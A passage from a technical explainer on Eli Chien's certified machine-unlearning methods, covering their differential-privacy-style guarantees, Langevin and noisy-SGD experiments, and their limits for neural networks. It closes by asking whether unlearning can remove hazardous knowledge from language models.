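# Eli Chien's certified unlearning guarantees and the removal of hazardous knowledge from AI models

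## What a certified unlearning guarantee says

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that some of what it was trained on no longer affects its behavior. The term covers two tasks. In the first, a person asks a company to delete their data, often under a law such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, and the company has to remove the data from its models as well as its databases. In the second, a developer wants to remove something the model should not have learned. Stanford AI Lab's *Machine Unlearning in 2024* lists toxicity, bias and dangerous knowledge as examples, and Liu's *Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* names bioweapons and cyberattacks. Stanford AI Lab considers formal guarantees welcome but not strictly necessary for such corrections, since no law requires them.

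Eli Chien, an assistant professor of electrical engineering at National Taiwan University, works on deletion for privacy, particularly methods that come with a mathematical proof. His work includes a paper on graph models with Chao Pan and Olgica Milenkovic at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2023, and two papers on noisy gradient descent with Haoyu Wang, Ziang Chen and Pan Li at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. In the abstract of a 2026 talk at Academia Sinica in Taiwan, Chien describes unlearning knowledge in language models as "significantly different from unlearning for privacy".

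### The retrained model as the standard

Suppose a developer is asked to delete some of the data used to train a model. The records to delete form the forget set, and the rest form the retain set. Erasing the forget set from storage does not change the model, which may have memorised parts of it. The safe option is to retrain from scratch on the retain set, using the same procedure. The deleted records have no influence on the retrained model, but retraining takes about as much computation as the original training, so it is impractical for a company that receives frequent requests.

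Unlearning methods aim to produce roughly the same model as retraining, with less computation. Heuristic methods have no proof that they achieve this, so researchers can judge them only by tests. Certified methods come with a proof that the result is statistically close to the retrained model.

The guarantee has to be statistical because it is not enough for the two models to have similar parameters. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a linear model in which every training example has an input feature of its own. If an example was never in the training data, its feature gets a weight of exactly zero. An unlearning method might shrink a removed example's weight to 0.001, but anyone who looked at the weight would still know that the example had been there.

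Certified methods get around this with randomness. They add noise, so that training or unlearning, run many times over, yields a spread of different models. The definition then compares two probability distributions. For every set T of possible models, it requires both

P(unlearned model is in T) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model is in T) + δ

P(retrained model is in T) ≤ e^ε · P(unlearned model is in T) + δ

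T can stand for any property an observer might check, such as "gives this person's record an unusually low error". Epsilon (ε) limits how much more likely the property can be under one procedure than under the other. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails. If both are zero, the two distributions are identical. Ignoring delta, an epsilon of 1 means a property can be up to about 2.7 times as likely under one procedure as under the other. An observer given a model that is equally likely to be unlearned or retrained can then correctly guess which it is at most 73% of the time. At epsilon 0.01, that limit is barely above 50%.

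So the observer cannot reliably tell a model that once contained the record from one that never did. This holds for any test, including membership inference attacks, which are used to determine whether a given record was in the training data. The definition needs both inequalities because a test can raise a false alarm or miss a real case, and a bound in one direction does not control both errors.

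The form of the condition comes from differential privacy, an older standard under which the output of training must barely change when one record changes. Chien, Pan and Milenkovic (2022), in *Certified Graph Unlearning*, explain that if training is differentially private, the model already meets the unlearning condition and the developer need not update it. The reverse does not hold, as Guo and colleagues show with the example of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its training examples. It is not private, yet deleting an example from the store removes it perfectly. Differential privacy usually reduces accuracy considerably, and certified unlearning is a compromise between accepting that loss and fully retraining the model at every request.

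For their proofs, Chien, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Langevin Unlearning*, measure closeness by the Rényi difference. For two distributions P and Q and a chosen order α greater than 1, the Rényi divergence is

D(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · log E{ (P(x)/Q(x))^α }

where E is the average over models x drawn from Q. A higher order gives more weight to the rare models that would betray which procedure produced them. The Rényi difference is the larger of D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P), so it too works in both directions, and the paper uses "privacy loss" as another name for it. To get back to the usual epsilon, one adds log(1/δ)/(α − 1) to the privacy loss and picks the order that makes the sum smallest.

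The proofs compare adjacent datasets, which are the same size and differ in one record, so deleting a record means replacing it with another. In the experiments, the researchers replaced the unwanted record with random features and a random label, and the retrained model is trained on the dataset that includes this replacement.

### A property of the procedure

All these probabilities are defined over repeated runs of training and unlearning, so they can't be determined from one finished model. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) make this argument in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. Gradient descent updates a model using the average gradient over a small batch of examples, and different batches can have almost the same average. A dishonest developer could replace each batch in the training log that contains the unwanted record with one that doesn't,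 arrive at the same parameters, and present the unchanged model as one that was never trained on the record. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only for algorithms, and that the only claim an auditor can check is that the developer ran a particular algorithm.

*The Measure of Deception* (2025) offers a partial answer. Under a mild assumption about the data, the chance of drawing such a substitute at random is extremely small. This is more reassuring about accidents than about a dishonest developer, who has every reason to engineer a substitute.

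Testing a guarantee also means running the whole procedure many times, as the auditor in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) does. In each run, a random half of the candidate batches are used in training and then unlearned, and the other half are never used. The auditor examines the unlearned model and guesses which batches were used. Guesses that reliably beat chance give a lower bound on the true epsilon.

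The audit found very small lower bounds on epsilon for methods with proofs, including the noisy fine-tuning that *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) proposed with no assumptions about the loss. Heuristic methods often had lower bounds above 50 or 60, and an epsilon of 50 permits a likelihood ratio of more than 10^21, which is no protection. Such an audit can refute a guarantee but cannot establish one. Ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set did badly, even though it looks much like Chien's method. Chien's method differs in its noise and in how the model is trained before the unlearning request.

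### From graphs to gradients

Chien's first certified method was for graphs, where deletion is more complicated than usual. In Cora, a standard dataset of scientific papers linked by citations, a graph model classifies each paper after repeatedly mixing its features with those of its neighbours, so removing one paper changes the inputs for others. Chien and colleagues handle requests to delete a node's features, a link, or a whole node. They adapt a method from Guo and colleagues, which adds noise to the loss during the original training and takes a single Newton step after a deletion. The step uses the curvature of the loss to move the parameters close to the best ones for the updated data, and the noise masks the error that remains. Most of the proof bounds that error. For node features, the bound grows with the number of neighbours, so well-connected nodes are harder to delete.

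*Efficient Model Updates for Approximate Unlearning of Graph-Structured Data*, the conference version by Chien, Pan and Milenkovic, reports deleting 200 of Cora's 1,208 training nodes at epsilon 1. Accuracy fell by 0.1%, and the update ran four times as fast as retraining. But a Newton step requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter, which becomes impractical as models grow. The methods in the 2024 papers avoid this inversion by using only gradients.

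### Langevin unlearning step by step

Training repeats one update:

x ← Π( x − η·g(x) + √(2ησ²)·W )

Here x stands for the model's parameters, η for the step size and g(x) for the gradient of the loss, averaged over the whole dataset. The developer clips each record's gradient to a maximum length M before averaging, which limits how far any single record can move the model. W is Gaussian noise, drawn afresh at every step, and σ sets its size. The projection Π returns the parameters to a ball of fixed radius if they leave it. The method is named after Langevin dynamics, a physics model of a particle that drifts downhill while being hit by random collisions.

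Because of the noise, training settles on a distribution over model parameters rather than a single set. Chien and colleagues prove that each dataset has exactly one such stationary distribution, which training approaches from any starting point. A training run can be thought of as drawing one model from this distribution. The distributions for adjacent datasets overlap because clipping limits how far one record can shift the distribution, and the noise blurs that shift.

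The Rényi difference between the old dataset's cloud and the new one's is the initial privacy loss, d(0). For a strongly convex loss, one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, it obeys

d(0) ≤ 4αS²M² / (mσ²n²)

where S is the number of records to delete, n the size of the dataset and m a measure of how steeply the bowl curves. Ten times as much data makes the bound a hundred times smaller. More noise also shrinks it, at the expense of accuracy.

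When a request arrives, the developer swaps out the records and carries on with the same update on the new data, starting from the model in hand. The process now heads for the new dataset's cloud, and that cloud is the distribution of a model retrained to convergence. With the settings in the paper's experiments, the privacy loss after K further steps obeys

d(K) ≤ d(0) · e^(−mηK/α)

The bound shrinks exponentially, and the developer can stop as soon as it is small enough. Unlike some rival methods, this one never requires the developer to keep a noise-free copy of the parameters. For losses that are not bowl-shaped, the paper proves a much weaker bound of the same general form.

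Unlearning takes fewer steps than retraining because it starts closer to the target. The number of steps needed is roughly (α/mη) times the logarithm of the starting distance divided by the target distance. Retraining starts from random parameters independent of the data, typically at a distance that does not shrink as the dataset grows, while unlearning starts at d(0), which falls with the square of n. The number of steps saved therefore grows with the logarithm of n but does not depend on how strict the guarantee is, so it is a smaller share of the total when the target is very strict. If d(0) already meets the target, the developer does not need to run any unlearning steps.

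### What the experiments found

Chien and colleagues tested the method on logistic regression, a simple classifier whose loss is strongly convex when it includes a standard penalty on large weights. One task was to tell handwritten 3s from 8s in 11,982 MNIST images. The other was to sort the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs into ten classes. For the photographs, a ready-made neural network, ResNet18, turned each image into a list of features. They applied training and unlearning only to the logistic regression on top, so the guarantee does not cover the network. Delta was 1/n, and the results are averages over 100 trials. They mainly compared the method with Descent-to-Delete, a 2021 method by Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi that runs gradient descent without noise and then adds noise to the final parameters.

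In the test with one deleted record, Langevin unlearning took a single step. For epsilon between 0.1 and 5, it was clearly more accurate than one step of Descent-to-Delete, even though Descent-to-Delete was allowed to keep its noise-free parameters. Its accuracy was also close to that of retraining for 10,000 steps. However, with the paper's constants for MNIST at epsilon 1, that one step lowers the bound on privacy loss by less than half a percent. Nearly all the protection comes from the noise in the original training, which had to be strong enough to make the model differentially private at almost the same epsilon before any deletion request.

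Deleting 100 records at once is a better test of the unlearning steps themselves. When training used little noise, the initial guarantee was very weak, with an epsilon of about 100 in one setting, and unlearning steps brought it down to the target of 1. This took up to about 2,500 steps, compared with 10,000 for retraining, at similar accuracy. The fourfold gap is only a rough guide, because the researchers chose 10,000 steps to make sure every method converged, and they deliberately started training far from any good solution, with weights centred on 1,000.

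Deletion requests that arrive one after another are harder to handle. The Rényi difference does not obey the ordinary triangle inequality, so the proof must double the order α with each request, and the bound quickly loosens. When the researchers deleted the 100 records in groups of 20, Langevin unlearning needed 40% fewer steps than Descent-to-Delete, but with groups of five it could need more steps than Descent-to-Delete.

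*Certified Machine Unlearning via Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2024) fixes much of this. The update is the same, except that each step uses a small batch of the data, with the batches taken in a fixed order. The proof tracks how far apart the parameters of two runs on adjacent datasets can drift, using the infinite Wasserstein distance, which does obey the triangle inequality, and converts that distance into a privacy loss only at the end. The bound therefore grows in proportion to the number of requests, whereas the earlier one grew exponentially. Smaller batches allow more steps in each pass over the data and so speed up unlearning, but very small ones hurt accuracy and make training unstable.

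The tests again used MNIST, this time with a smaller CIFAR-10 task of telling cats from ships in 10,000 images. For 100 deletions at epsilon 1, the method needed about 2% of the gradient computations of Descent-to-Delete and Langevin unlearning when it used batches of 128, and about 10% when each step used the full dataset. Accuracy was similar throughout. With full batches the algorithm is identical to Langevin unlearning, so the saving over that method comes entirely from a sharper proof, which lets the developer stop sooner. For a single deletion, however, the older analysis gives the tighter bound.

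### Why insist on a proof

Chien wants proofs because tests, though easier to produce and perhaps enough for many purposes, leave some people out. *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, a 2025 paper that Chien wrote with Rongzhe Wei and others, argues that unlearning should be judged by its worst case because everyone has the right to be forgotten. The usual evaluation deletes randomly chosen records, so it reveals little about unusual ones, which models tend to memorise most. In experiments on two language models with six unlearning methods, records tied to minority groups in most cases leaked at least 20% more than the standard evaluation suggested.

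A certified guarantee avoids this blind spot because its inequalities must hold for every record in every dataset the proof covers. According to the same paper, however, certified methods depend on assumptions that large language models do not meet.

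## Where the proofs hold and where they stop

Chien's unlearning step is ordinary noisy training on the updated data. To prove that it works, Chien and colleagues compare two runs on that data, one starting from a model trained on the deleted record and the other from a model never trained on it. If the runs end up close together, the starting point, and therefore the deleted record, has little effect on the result. Whether they end up close depends on the shape of the loss.

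### Why a bowl-shaped loss helps

On a strongly convex loss, every step brings the two runs closer. A simple example is the loss mx²/2 for a single parameter x. Its gradient is mx, so a step of size η takes x to (1 − ηm)x, and the distance between any two models shrinks by the same factor. With ηm = 0.01, 100 steps cut the distance to 37% of its starting value, and 500 steps cut it to under 1%. Adding the same draw of noise to both models leaves the distance between them unchanged.

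The noise also turns a small distance between models into a small difference between distributions. If the runs start at most Z apart and each step adds noise of variance s², then after K steps

D ≤ αZ²/(2s²) · c^(2K), with c = 1 − ηm

A loss can also be convex without being strongly convex, like a valley with a flat floor. Gradient steps then never move two models farther apart, but they don't bring them closer along the floor. Only the noise reduces the privacy loss there, and the factor c^(2K) becomes 1/K, so halving the privacy loss takes twice as many steps. The starting distance Z can also grow with every pass of the original training until it reaches the diameter of the ball that holds the parameters, at which point unlearning has no proven advantage over retraining. In an example from Chien and colleagues, with a ball of diameter 10 and batches of 128, this happens after 640 passes.

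The training loss of a neural network is not convex. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the parameters but leaves the outputs the same, so every good solution has copies elsewhere, generally with worse models in between. Training can move two models on opposite sides of such a region toward different solutions. A gradient step can then increase the distance between them by a factor of up to 1 + ηL, where η is the step size and L limits how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters change. With ηL = 0.01, the distance can grow 20,000-fold in 1,000 steps.

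The theorem for noisy stochastic gradient descent requires a convex loss, and Chien and colleagues leave extending it to non-convex losses as an open problem. They had solved the corresponding problem for differential privacy but did not know whether the solution would carry over to unlearning.

### A guarantee that takes 10^92 steps

The theorem in *Langevin Unlearning* covers non-convex losses because it follows the whole distribution of models. Even when the loss has many valleys, noise eventually carries a model from any valley to any other, so training still has a single stationary distribution. The loss has to be smooth, which excludes networks with the common ReLU activation, whose slope jumps at zero. The harder problem is how long the noise takes to move a model between valleys.

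At each step, the logarithm of the bound on privacy loss falls by r/α, where

r = ln( 1 + 2ησ² / ((1 + ηL)²·C) )

C is a log-Sobolev constant, which measures how slowly a noisy process forgets where it started. High barriers between valleys make it large. Chien and colleagues prove that during unlearning it never exceeds

6·(4(R + ηM)² + 2ησ²) · exp( 4(R + ηM)² / (2ησ²) )

where R is the radius of the ball and M the maximum length of a gradient. Nothing else about the loss enters this ceiling, so it has to allow for the worst landscape that could fit in the ball.

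The ceiling on C is enormous even at modest settings. With R = M = L = 1, η = 0.01, σ = 1 and α = 2, the exponent is 4.0804/0.02, or about 204, and the ceiling is about 10^90. If C is at that ceiling, halving the privacy loss takes about 7 × 10^91 steps, compared with 139 on a strongly convex loss with m = 1 and the same settings.

More noise reduces the number of steps but ruins the model. At σ = 10, the formula gives about 200 steps, and each step adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 to every parameter. The parameters are confined to a ball of radius 1, so little of what the model learned could survive.

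The theorem also assumes that the original training ran until it was close to its stationary distribution. The same constant governs how fast training gets there, so the bound cannot show that this assumption holds for a neural network.

Chien and colleagues acknowledge that the non-convex bound "currently is not tight enough to be applied in practice", and they ran experiments only on logistic regression. They defend the theorem as showing that a finite guarantee is possible for non-convex losses, which to their knowledge no earlier framework for approximate unlearning had shown. They also expect the constant to improve, and suggest assuming more about the structure of the loss, working with a weaker inequality whose constant may be easier to track, or using faster algorithms from the literature on random sampling.

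The number of parameters does not appear in the bound, which is an advantage, but larger networks generally need a larger ball, and the exponent grows with the square of the ball's radius.

### The cost of a large deletion

The bound on the initial privacy loss grows with (S/n)², the square of the share of records deleted, for both convex and non-convex losses. Deleting 10,000 of a million records makes the bound 10^8 times larger than deleting one.

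With the settings above, the larger deletion requires about 3,700 extra steps for a strongly convex loss, which is manageable. Under the non-convex bound, it requires about 27 more halvings, each taking 7 × 10^91 steps.

The advantage over retraining also shrinks when deletions are large, because removing a fixed share of the data, such as 1%, gives the same starting loss however large the dataset is. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a method that uses the curvature of the loss. The number of passes over the data grows only logarithmically as the guarantee gets stricter, but depends much more strongly on the share of data removed. Removing a whole subject from a language model could mean deleting a very large number of documents, even if someone could identify them all.

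### Langevin unlearning on language models

Wei and colleagues regard certified methods as unsuitable for large language models. In their study of minority data, on which Chien is last author, they still tried Langevin unlearning on two such models, as a heuristic with no certificate.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on 10,000 documents and Llama-2 7B on 50,000, then had each model unlearn 1% of its documents. For Llama-2, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. Because the unlearned documents all came from the fine-tuning data, the study does not address what the models had learned in pretraining, where language models acquire most of their knowledge.

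One dataset consisted of emails from the energy company Enron that contain phone numbers. Houston's area code, 713, appears 135,307 times in it, and Allentown's, 484, appears once. Wei and colleagues compared three forget sets of equal size:

- **Random:** emails picked at random, as in the usual evaluation.
- **Canary:** the same emails with every area code changed to the rarest one, so that any extra leakage must come from the area code.
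- **Minority:** real emails with the rarest area codes.

They measured leakage with membership inference attacks on the forget set. The leakage score is how much better the attack performs on the unlearned model than on a retrained one, as a fraction of its performance on the retrained model. The ideal score is zero. A negative score means the model has forgotten too much, which also distinguishes it from a retrained model. They limited each unlearning method to the computation needed for ten passes over the forget set.

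These are the scores on the phone-number emails for an attack called Min-K%, which looks at the words to which a model assigns the lowest probability:

| Method | GPT-2, random | GPT-2, canary | GPT-2, minority | Llama-2, random | Llama-2, canary | Llama-2, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.300 | 0.447 | 0.524 | 0.076 | 0.115 | 0.179 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.151 | 0.242 | 0.171 | −0.625 | −0.459 | −0.517 |
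| Retraining the last layers | 0.092 | 0.215 | 0.223 | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.189 |
| SCRUB | 0.295 | 0.450 | 0.527 | 0.074 | −0.031 | 0.177 |
| Langevin unlearning | 0.160 | 0.258 | 0.264 | 0.033 | 0.055 | 0.091 |

Gradient ascent changes the parameters to raise the loss on the forget set. SCRUB pushes the model's predictions away from the originals on the forget set and keeps them close to the originals on other data. Langevin unlearning removed roughly half the leakage in every case. The remaining leakage was over 60% higher for canaries than for random emails on both models, and nearly three times as high for minority emails as for random ones on Llama-2.

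Some other methods had lower scores in some tests. Gradient ascent did about as well on GPT-2 here, but it badly damaged the model when the researchers repeated the test with rare email domains. Wei and colleagues found that Langevin unlearning offered the best balance of privacy and utility, judged by the worst leakage across the three forget sets and the quality of the model's text predictions. It was the only method they tested that adds noise, which they suggest may be crucial.

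Langevin unlearning also uses noise and clipped gradients in the original fine-tuning, so some of its advantage in this comparison may come from starting with a model that memorized less. Without a usable bound, the scores show only how the method performed against three particular attacks.

### Later certificates for neural networks

*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* uses clipping to avoid assumptions about the loss. The method first shrinks the trained model's parameters to fit inside a ball, then trains on the retain set with noise, limiting the length of every gradient. For any loss, two runs start no further apart than the width of the ball, and each step adds only a limited amount to the gap that the noise has to cover.

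The proof allows any two starting points in the ball, so it holds regardless of the size of the forget set. Relying on differential privacy alone sacrifices far more accuracy for large deletions. In a test on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the researchers kept a pretrained network fixed and unlearned only the three layers on top. Noisy fine-tuning reached 60% accuracy in 32 passes over the data, while retraining took 34 passes. A differentially private model never got above 20%, even with epsilon at 50 instead of 1.

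The networks that the researchers trained and unlearned in full were tiny, with about 4,000 and 20,000 parameters. The researchers deleted 10% of the data at epsilon 1. In the larger network, 30 noisy steps destroyed nearly all the accuracy, but ordinary fine-tuning then brought it to 50% in 23 passes, compared with 30 for retraining. Bigger networks have more trouble recovering because the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters. At the same noise per parameter, the total for a model with 7 billion parameters would be about 600 times that for one with 20,000.

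In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) ran the method on ViT-Tiny, a small image model. Its accuracy fell from 88% to below 20%, and 300 further steps of fine-tuning did not restore it.

They trace part of the problem to the worst-case proof. Suppose noisy fine-tuning reached good accuracy from the trained model in far fewer steps than retraining needs. The guarantee covers every starting point, including random parameters, so the same number of steps would usually have to succeed from there too. At epsilon 1, if fine-tuning has a 10% chance of failing from the trained model, it has at most about a 27% chance of failing from random parameters. But training from random parameters is retraining, so retraining would be nearly as fast. Chien's proofs avoid this problem by using the fact that the old and new models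 start close together, which is also why they need assumptions about how the original training ran.

Dolgova and Stich's alternative adds noise to one block of parameters at a time. It also replaces the width of the ball with an estimate of the distance between the original and retrained models. After one class was deleted from CIFAR-10, it reached 83% test accuracy in under a minute, while retraining reached 86% in 46 minutes. They tested it on a network with 4.36 million parameters and on two standard image models. They estimated the distance from ten pairs of training runs, leaving the deleted data out of one run in each pair. If the estimate is too low, the stated epsilon is too low as well. A different kind of deletion requires a new estimate.

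Both methods compare the unlearned model with a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy steps. Mu and Klabjan (2026), in *Descend or Rewind?*, call this a weaker guarantee than closeness to a retrained model without those steps. For instance, the weaker guarantee would still hold if the noise wiped out everything in both models.

Mu and Klabjan keep the stronger comparison. Their method resumes training on the retain set from a checkpoint saved during the original training, then adds noise once at the end. For non-convex losses, the required noise is proportional to (1 + ηL)^T − (1 + ηL)^K, where T is the number of original training steps and K is the number redone. With ηL = 0.01 and T = 1,000, redoing 90% of the training reduces the noise by only 37%. The proof also multiplies the noise by a factor of nearly 500,000 at an epsilon of 1 and a delta of about 10^−5.

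Their experiments used a small network for hospital records and ResNet-18, a standard image network, for photographs of faces. The main comparisons left out the noise, so they do not show how much the certificate would reduce accuracy. Continuing to train ResNet-18 from its final parameters hardly changed it, apparently because it was stuck at a point where the gradient was almost zero. Mu and Klabjan warn that the same could happen with Chien's approach, which also continues from the final model.

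These networks are all far smaller than modern language models. *Unlearning in LLMs* (January 2026), a survey, concluded that no certified method offered practical guarantees at that scale. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (May 2026) describes the fundamental limits of unlearning as largely unknown. Later work on certificates and provable bounds includes *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (October 2026) and *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds* (November 2026).

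### When the order of training matters

*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on matching a retrained model by gradient ascent. Developers train language models in stages, for example on general text, then on following instructions, then on safety, and the order of the stages affects the result. The paper considers two linear models trained on the same two datasets in opposite orders. The models end up different because they have more parameters than the data can determine. When both unlearn the same forget set by gradient ascent, their predictions move apart exponentially with the number of steps, so they cannot both match a single retrained model.

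Yu and colleagues found the same kind of divergence in language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on four datasets, changing when the forget set came in the order, and then used gradient ascent and two related methods to unlearn it. The loss of accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems varied by more than 20% depending on the order. Models generally unlearned the forget set most slowly when they had learned it last.

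The theorem applies to algorithms that use only gradients computed on the forget set. Yu and colleagues explicitly exclude methods that use retained data, prepare for unlearning during the original training, or rely on certified procedures with stronger assumptions, and Chien's methods do all three.

On a strongly convex loss, Chien's method descends on the retained data and multiplies the gap between two models by 1 − ηm at each step, so the order of earlier training stops mattering after enough steps. Gradient ascent on the forget set instead widens the gap, multiplying it by a factor greater than 1 in the directions that the forget set affects.

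There is no such assurance for a language model. The non-convex theorem implies that the starting point would eventually stop mattering, but its bound converges far too slowly to give a useful guarantee for a feasible number of steps. Two models that learned the same material in different orders could therefore still differ after that many steps of Langevin unlearning. A developer would also have to choose the order of training stages for the retrained model before measuring how close the unlearned model is to it.

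## Whether a model retrained without the data would be safe

Suppose someone overcame all these obstacles and certified a large language model with epsilon and delta both zero. The unlearned model would then have exactly the same distribution as the retrained model, and a person who had asked the developer to delete their data could ask for nothing more. A developer worried about hazardous knowledge, meaning knowledge that would help someone cause mass harm, would need a longer argument:

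1. The unlearned model matches the retrained model.
2. The retrained model lacks the dangerous capability.
3. So the unlearned model lacks the capability.

The certificate guarantees that the unlearned model is statistically close to one retrained without the data, but not that the retrained model would be safe. Chien's bounds depend on how many records the developer deletes, not on what the records contain, so they are the same for a thousand recipes as for a thousand virology papers.

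If the forget set is badly chosen, a certificate can prove that the hazardous capability survives unlearning in nearly every run. In the two inequalities that define certified unlearning, let T be the set of models that have the capability. If retraining produces such a model in 1% of runs, then at epsilon 1 and a negligible delta, unlearning produces one in at most 2.7% of runs. The inequalities also apply to the models outside T, so if retraining produces a capable model in 99% of runs, unlearning must produce one in at least 97%.

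Matching the retrained model and losing the capability are therefore independent, and all four combinations are possible:

| | Capability gone | Capability still there |
|---|---|---|
| **Matches the retrained model** | The knowledge came from a single document, which the developer deleted. | The developer deleted one textbook, but others in the retain set cover the same material. |
| **Does not match it** | The developer damaged the model until it could answer no chemistry questions at all, including ones the retrained model could answer. | The developer trained the model to refuse a few test questions, and it still answers others on the topic. |

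The damaged model in the bottom left is a privacy failure, like the methods with negative leakage scores in Wei and colleagues' study of minority data. It is not a safety failure, because forgetting too much makes the model less useful but not more dangerous.

### What the remaining data still teach

Whether the second premise holds depends on how much a model can learn about the forget set from the rest of the data. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues explain this with a memorization score in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026). An example's score is the probability that a model trained on all the data gets it right, minus the probability that a model trained without that example does. A photograph of a cat labeled as a chair has a high score, because nothing else in the data would lead a model to that answer. An ordinary photograph of a cat has a score close to zero,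 because a model retrained without it still recognizes the cat.

Perfect certified unlearning removes only the extra knowledge that came from training on the forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues propose calling this "untraining" and reserving "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behavior, of which the forget set S is only a sample. Untraining aims for a model trained without S, while unlearning aims for one trained without S_full, the set of all training examples of the behavior. They classify the removal of dangerous behaviors as unlearning.

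Their illustration is a dataset of shapes from which a developer deletes two circles and a star. The retrained model still classifies circles correctly because many others remain, but it gets the deleted star wrong because few other stars remain. Similarly, a model retrained without an obscure document would not learn instructions that appear only there, but it would still learn most of what a science student learns, because many other documents cover it.

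*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) also separates the two standards. For safety, it compares unlearned models with an "oracle" trained on data perfectly filtered to remove everything directly related to the capability. Privacy work uses the retrained model for this comparison.

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that removing data from a generative model's training set gives no guarantee about its outputs. They point to CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licenses. Its training set contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but the model can still draw a close likeness of the character because it learned from people's own photographs, such as snapshots from Disney World.

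This is a fairly mild case, because Mickey Mouse was visible in the photographs and a more thorough search could have found them. In another of their examples, a developer deletes one person's records and retrains the model, but keeps the records of many similar people. A user then supplies the person's address and other details, and the model correctly infers the person's state of health. A more thorough search would not have prevented this, because no document about that person's health was left to delete.

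### Drawing the line around a topic

A certified method needs a list of the records to forget. In a privacy request, the list is usually the data of the person who asked, though it can be hard to decide what to include when that person appears in the background of other people's photographs. For hazardous knowledge, someone has to decide which records belong on the list.

Bogen and colleagues accept that some items, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, are dangerous enough in themselves to remove, but most relevant material is not. A high-school chemistry curriculum contains enough to work out the formulas of some toxic molecules, but deleting it would remove far more than the developer intended. They also doubt that danger depends on the model alone. A user may lack only one harmless-looking detail, which no list of dangerous documents would include.

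The overlap also exists inside the model. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, writes that defensive and offensive security work share vocabulary and internal representations, as do vaccine research and work on making pathogens more transmissible. Trying to remove one member of such a pair tends to damage the other.

Existing datasets do not help much with the boundary either. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, observe that the retain set in effect defines what a model should forget, and that current datasets do not mark the boundary between the two in any detail. *Confess What You Know*, a 2026 paper on heuristic unlearning, found that too narrow a request left memorized data behind, while too broad a one badly damaged the rest of the model. When a request included material the model had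 not been trained on, that material caused most of the damage. A certified method avoids this mistake because its forget set is by definition part of the training data, but a request that is too narrow is just as much of a problem.

One way around the list is to specify what to keep and forget everything else, as *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) does. This also removes harmless abilities outside the chosen domain. With so broad a forget set, retraining would mean training a model from random parameters on the retained material alone. The researchers tried this, and the model failed to learn basic language and scored almost zero. Such a model would satisfy the second premise, but it would be useless.

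Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, think the difficulty is more fundamental than finding the right documents. They describe a progression from single data points, which a developer can identify, to general knowledge spread over many documents, to knowledge that is dangerous only in some contexts, and finally to capabilities that arise when a model combines several skills. These capabilities may not be traceable to particular training examples. A model that has lost its knowledge of a security exploit might reconstruct it from basic programming concepts, which no one would want to delete.

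They call privacy and legal compliance the "most viable application" of unlearning, because it concerns specific, identifiable data. They also warn that removing dangerous knowledge can weaken a model's own safeguards. A model that has unlearned how a security flaw works may fail to detect it in code it writes.

Barez and colleagues present these as open problems, and their examples of reconstruction are hypothetical. A model can rebuild missing knowledge more easily when it reasons well and has few steps to fill in, so the argument is stronger for a fact it can infer in one step than for a long laboratory procedure.

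### Facts that follow from other facts

Wei, Niu and colleagues, including Chien, measured the short-range version of this problem for ordinary encyclopedia facts in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025). Their opening example is a model that has supposedly unlearned that Mount Fuji is a volcano. If it can still output the facts that Mount Fuji has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters, anyone can infer the missing fact.

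The researchers represent what a model knows as a graph. Each link is a fact with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Paris, capital of, France", plus a measure of the model's confidence in it. To measure confidence, they ask the model whether the fact is true, with "Yes", "No" and "Unknown" as the options, and adjust the answers' probabilities to match how often the model is right. They then compute the entropy of the three probabilities, which is low when the model strongly favors one answer. A fact enters the graph if "Yes" is the most likely answer and the entropy is at most 1 bit. This threshold is generous because a model can meet it with only a 50% probability on "Yes".

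The researchers tested two open-weight models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and chose 200 facts for each to forget. The facts came from YAGO3-10, a database of more than a million facts drawn largely from Wikipedia and Wikidata. For each target fact, they collected the facts that the model still accepted and that formed a path of up to three steps from the target's subject to its object. OpenAI's o4-mini, acting as a judge, then rated from 0 to 5 how confidently one could infer the target from these supporting facts alone.

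To check the judge, the researchers took 50 targets, hid random parts of the supporting graphs and had three PhD students rate the same material. The students' ratings correlated strongly with the judge's. Some disagreements were the students' mistakes. For example, one student gave a score of 0 to a graph of 47 facts that included the target. The judge sometimes missed inferences that took several steps.

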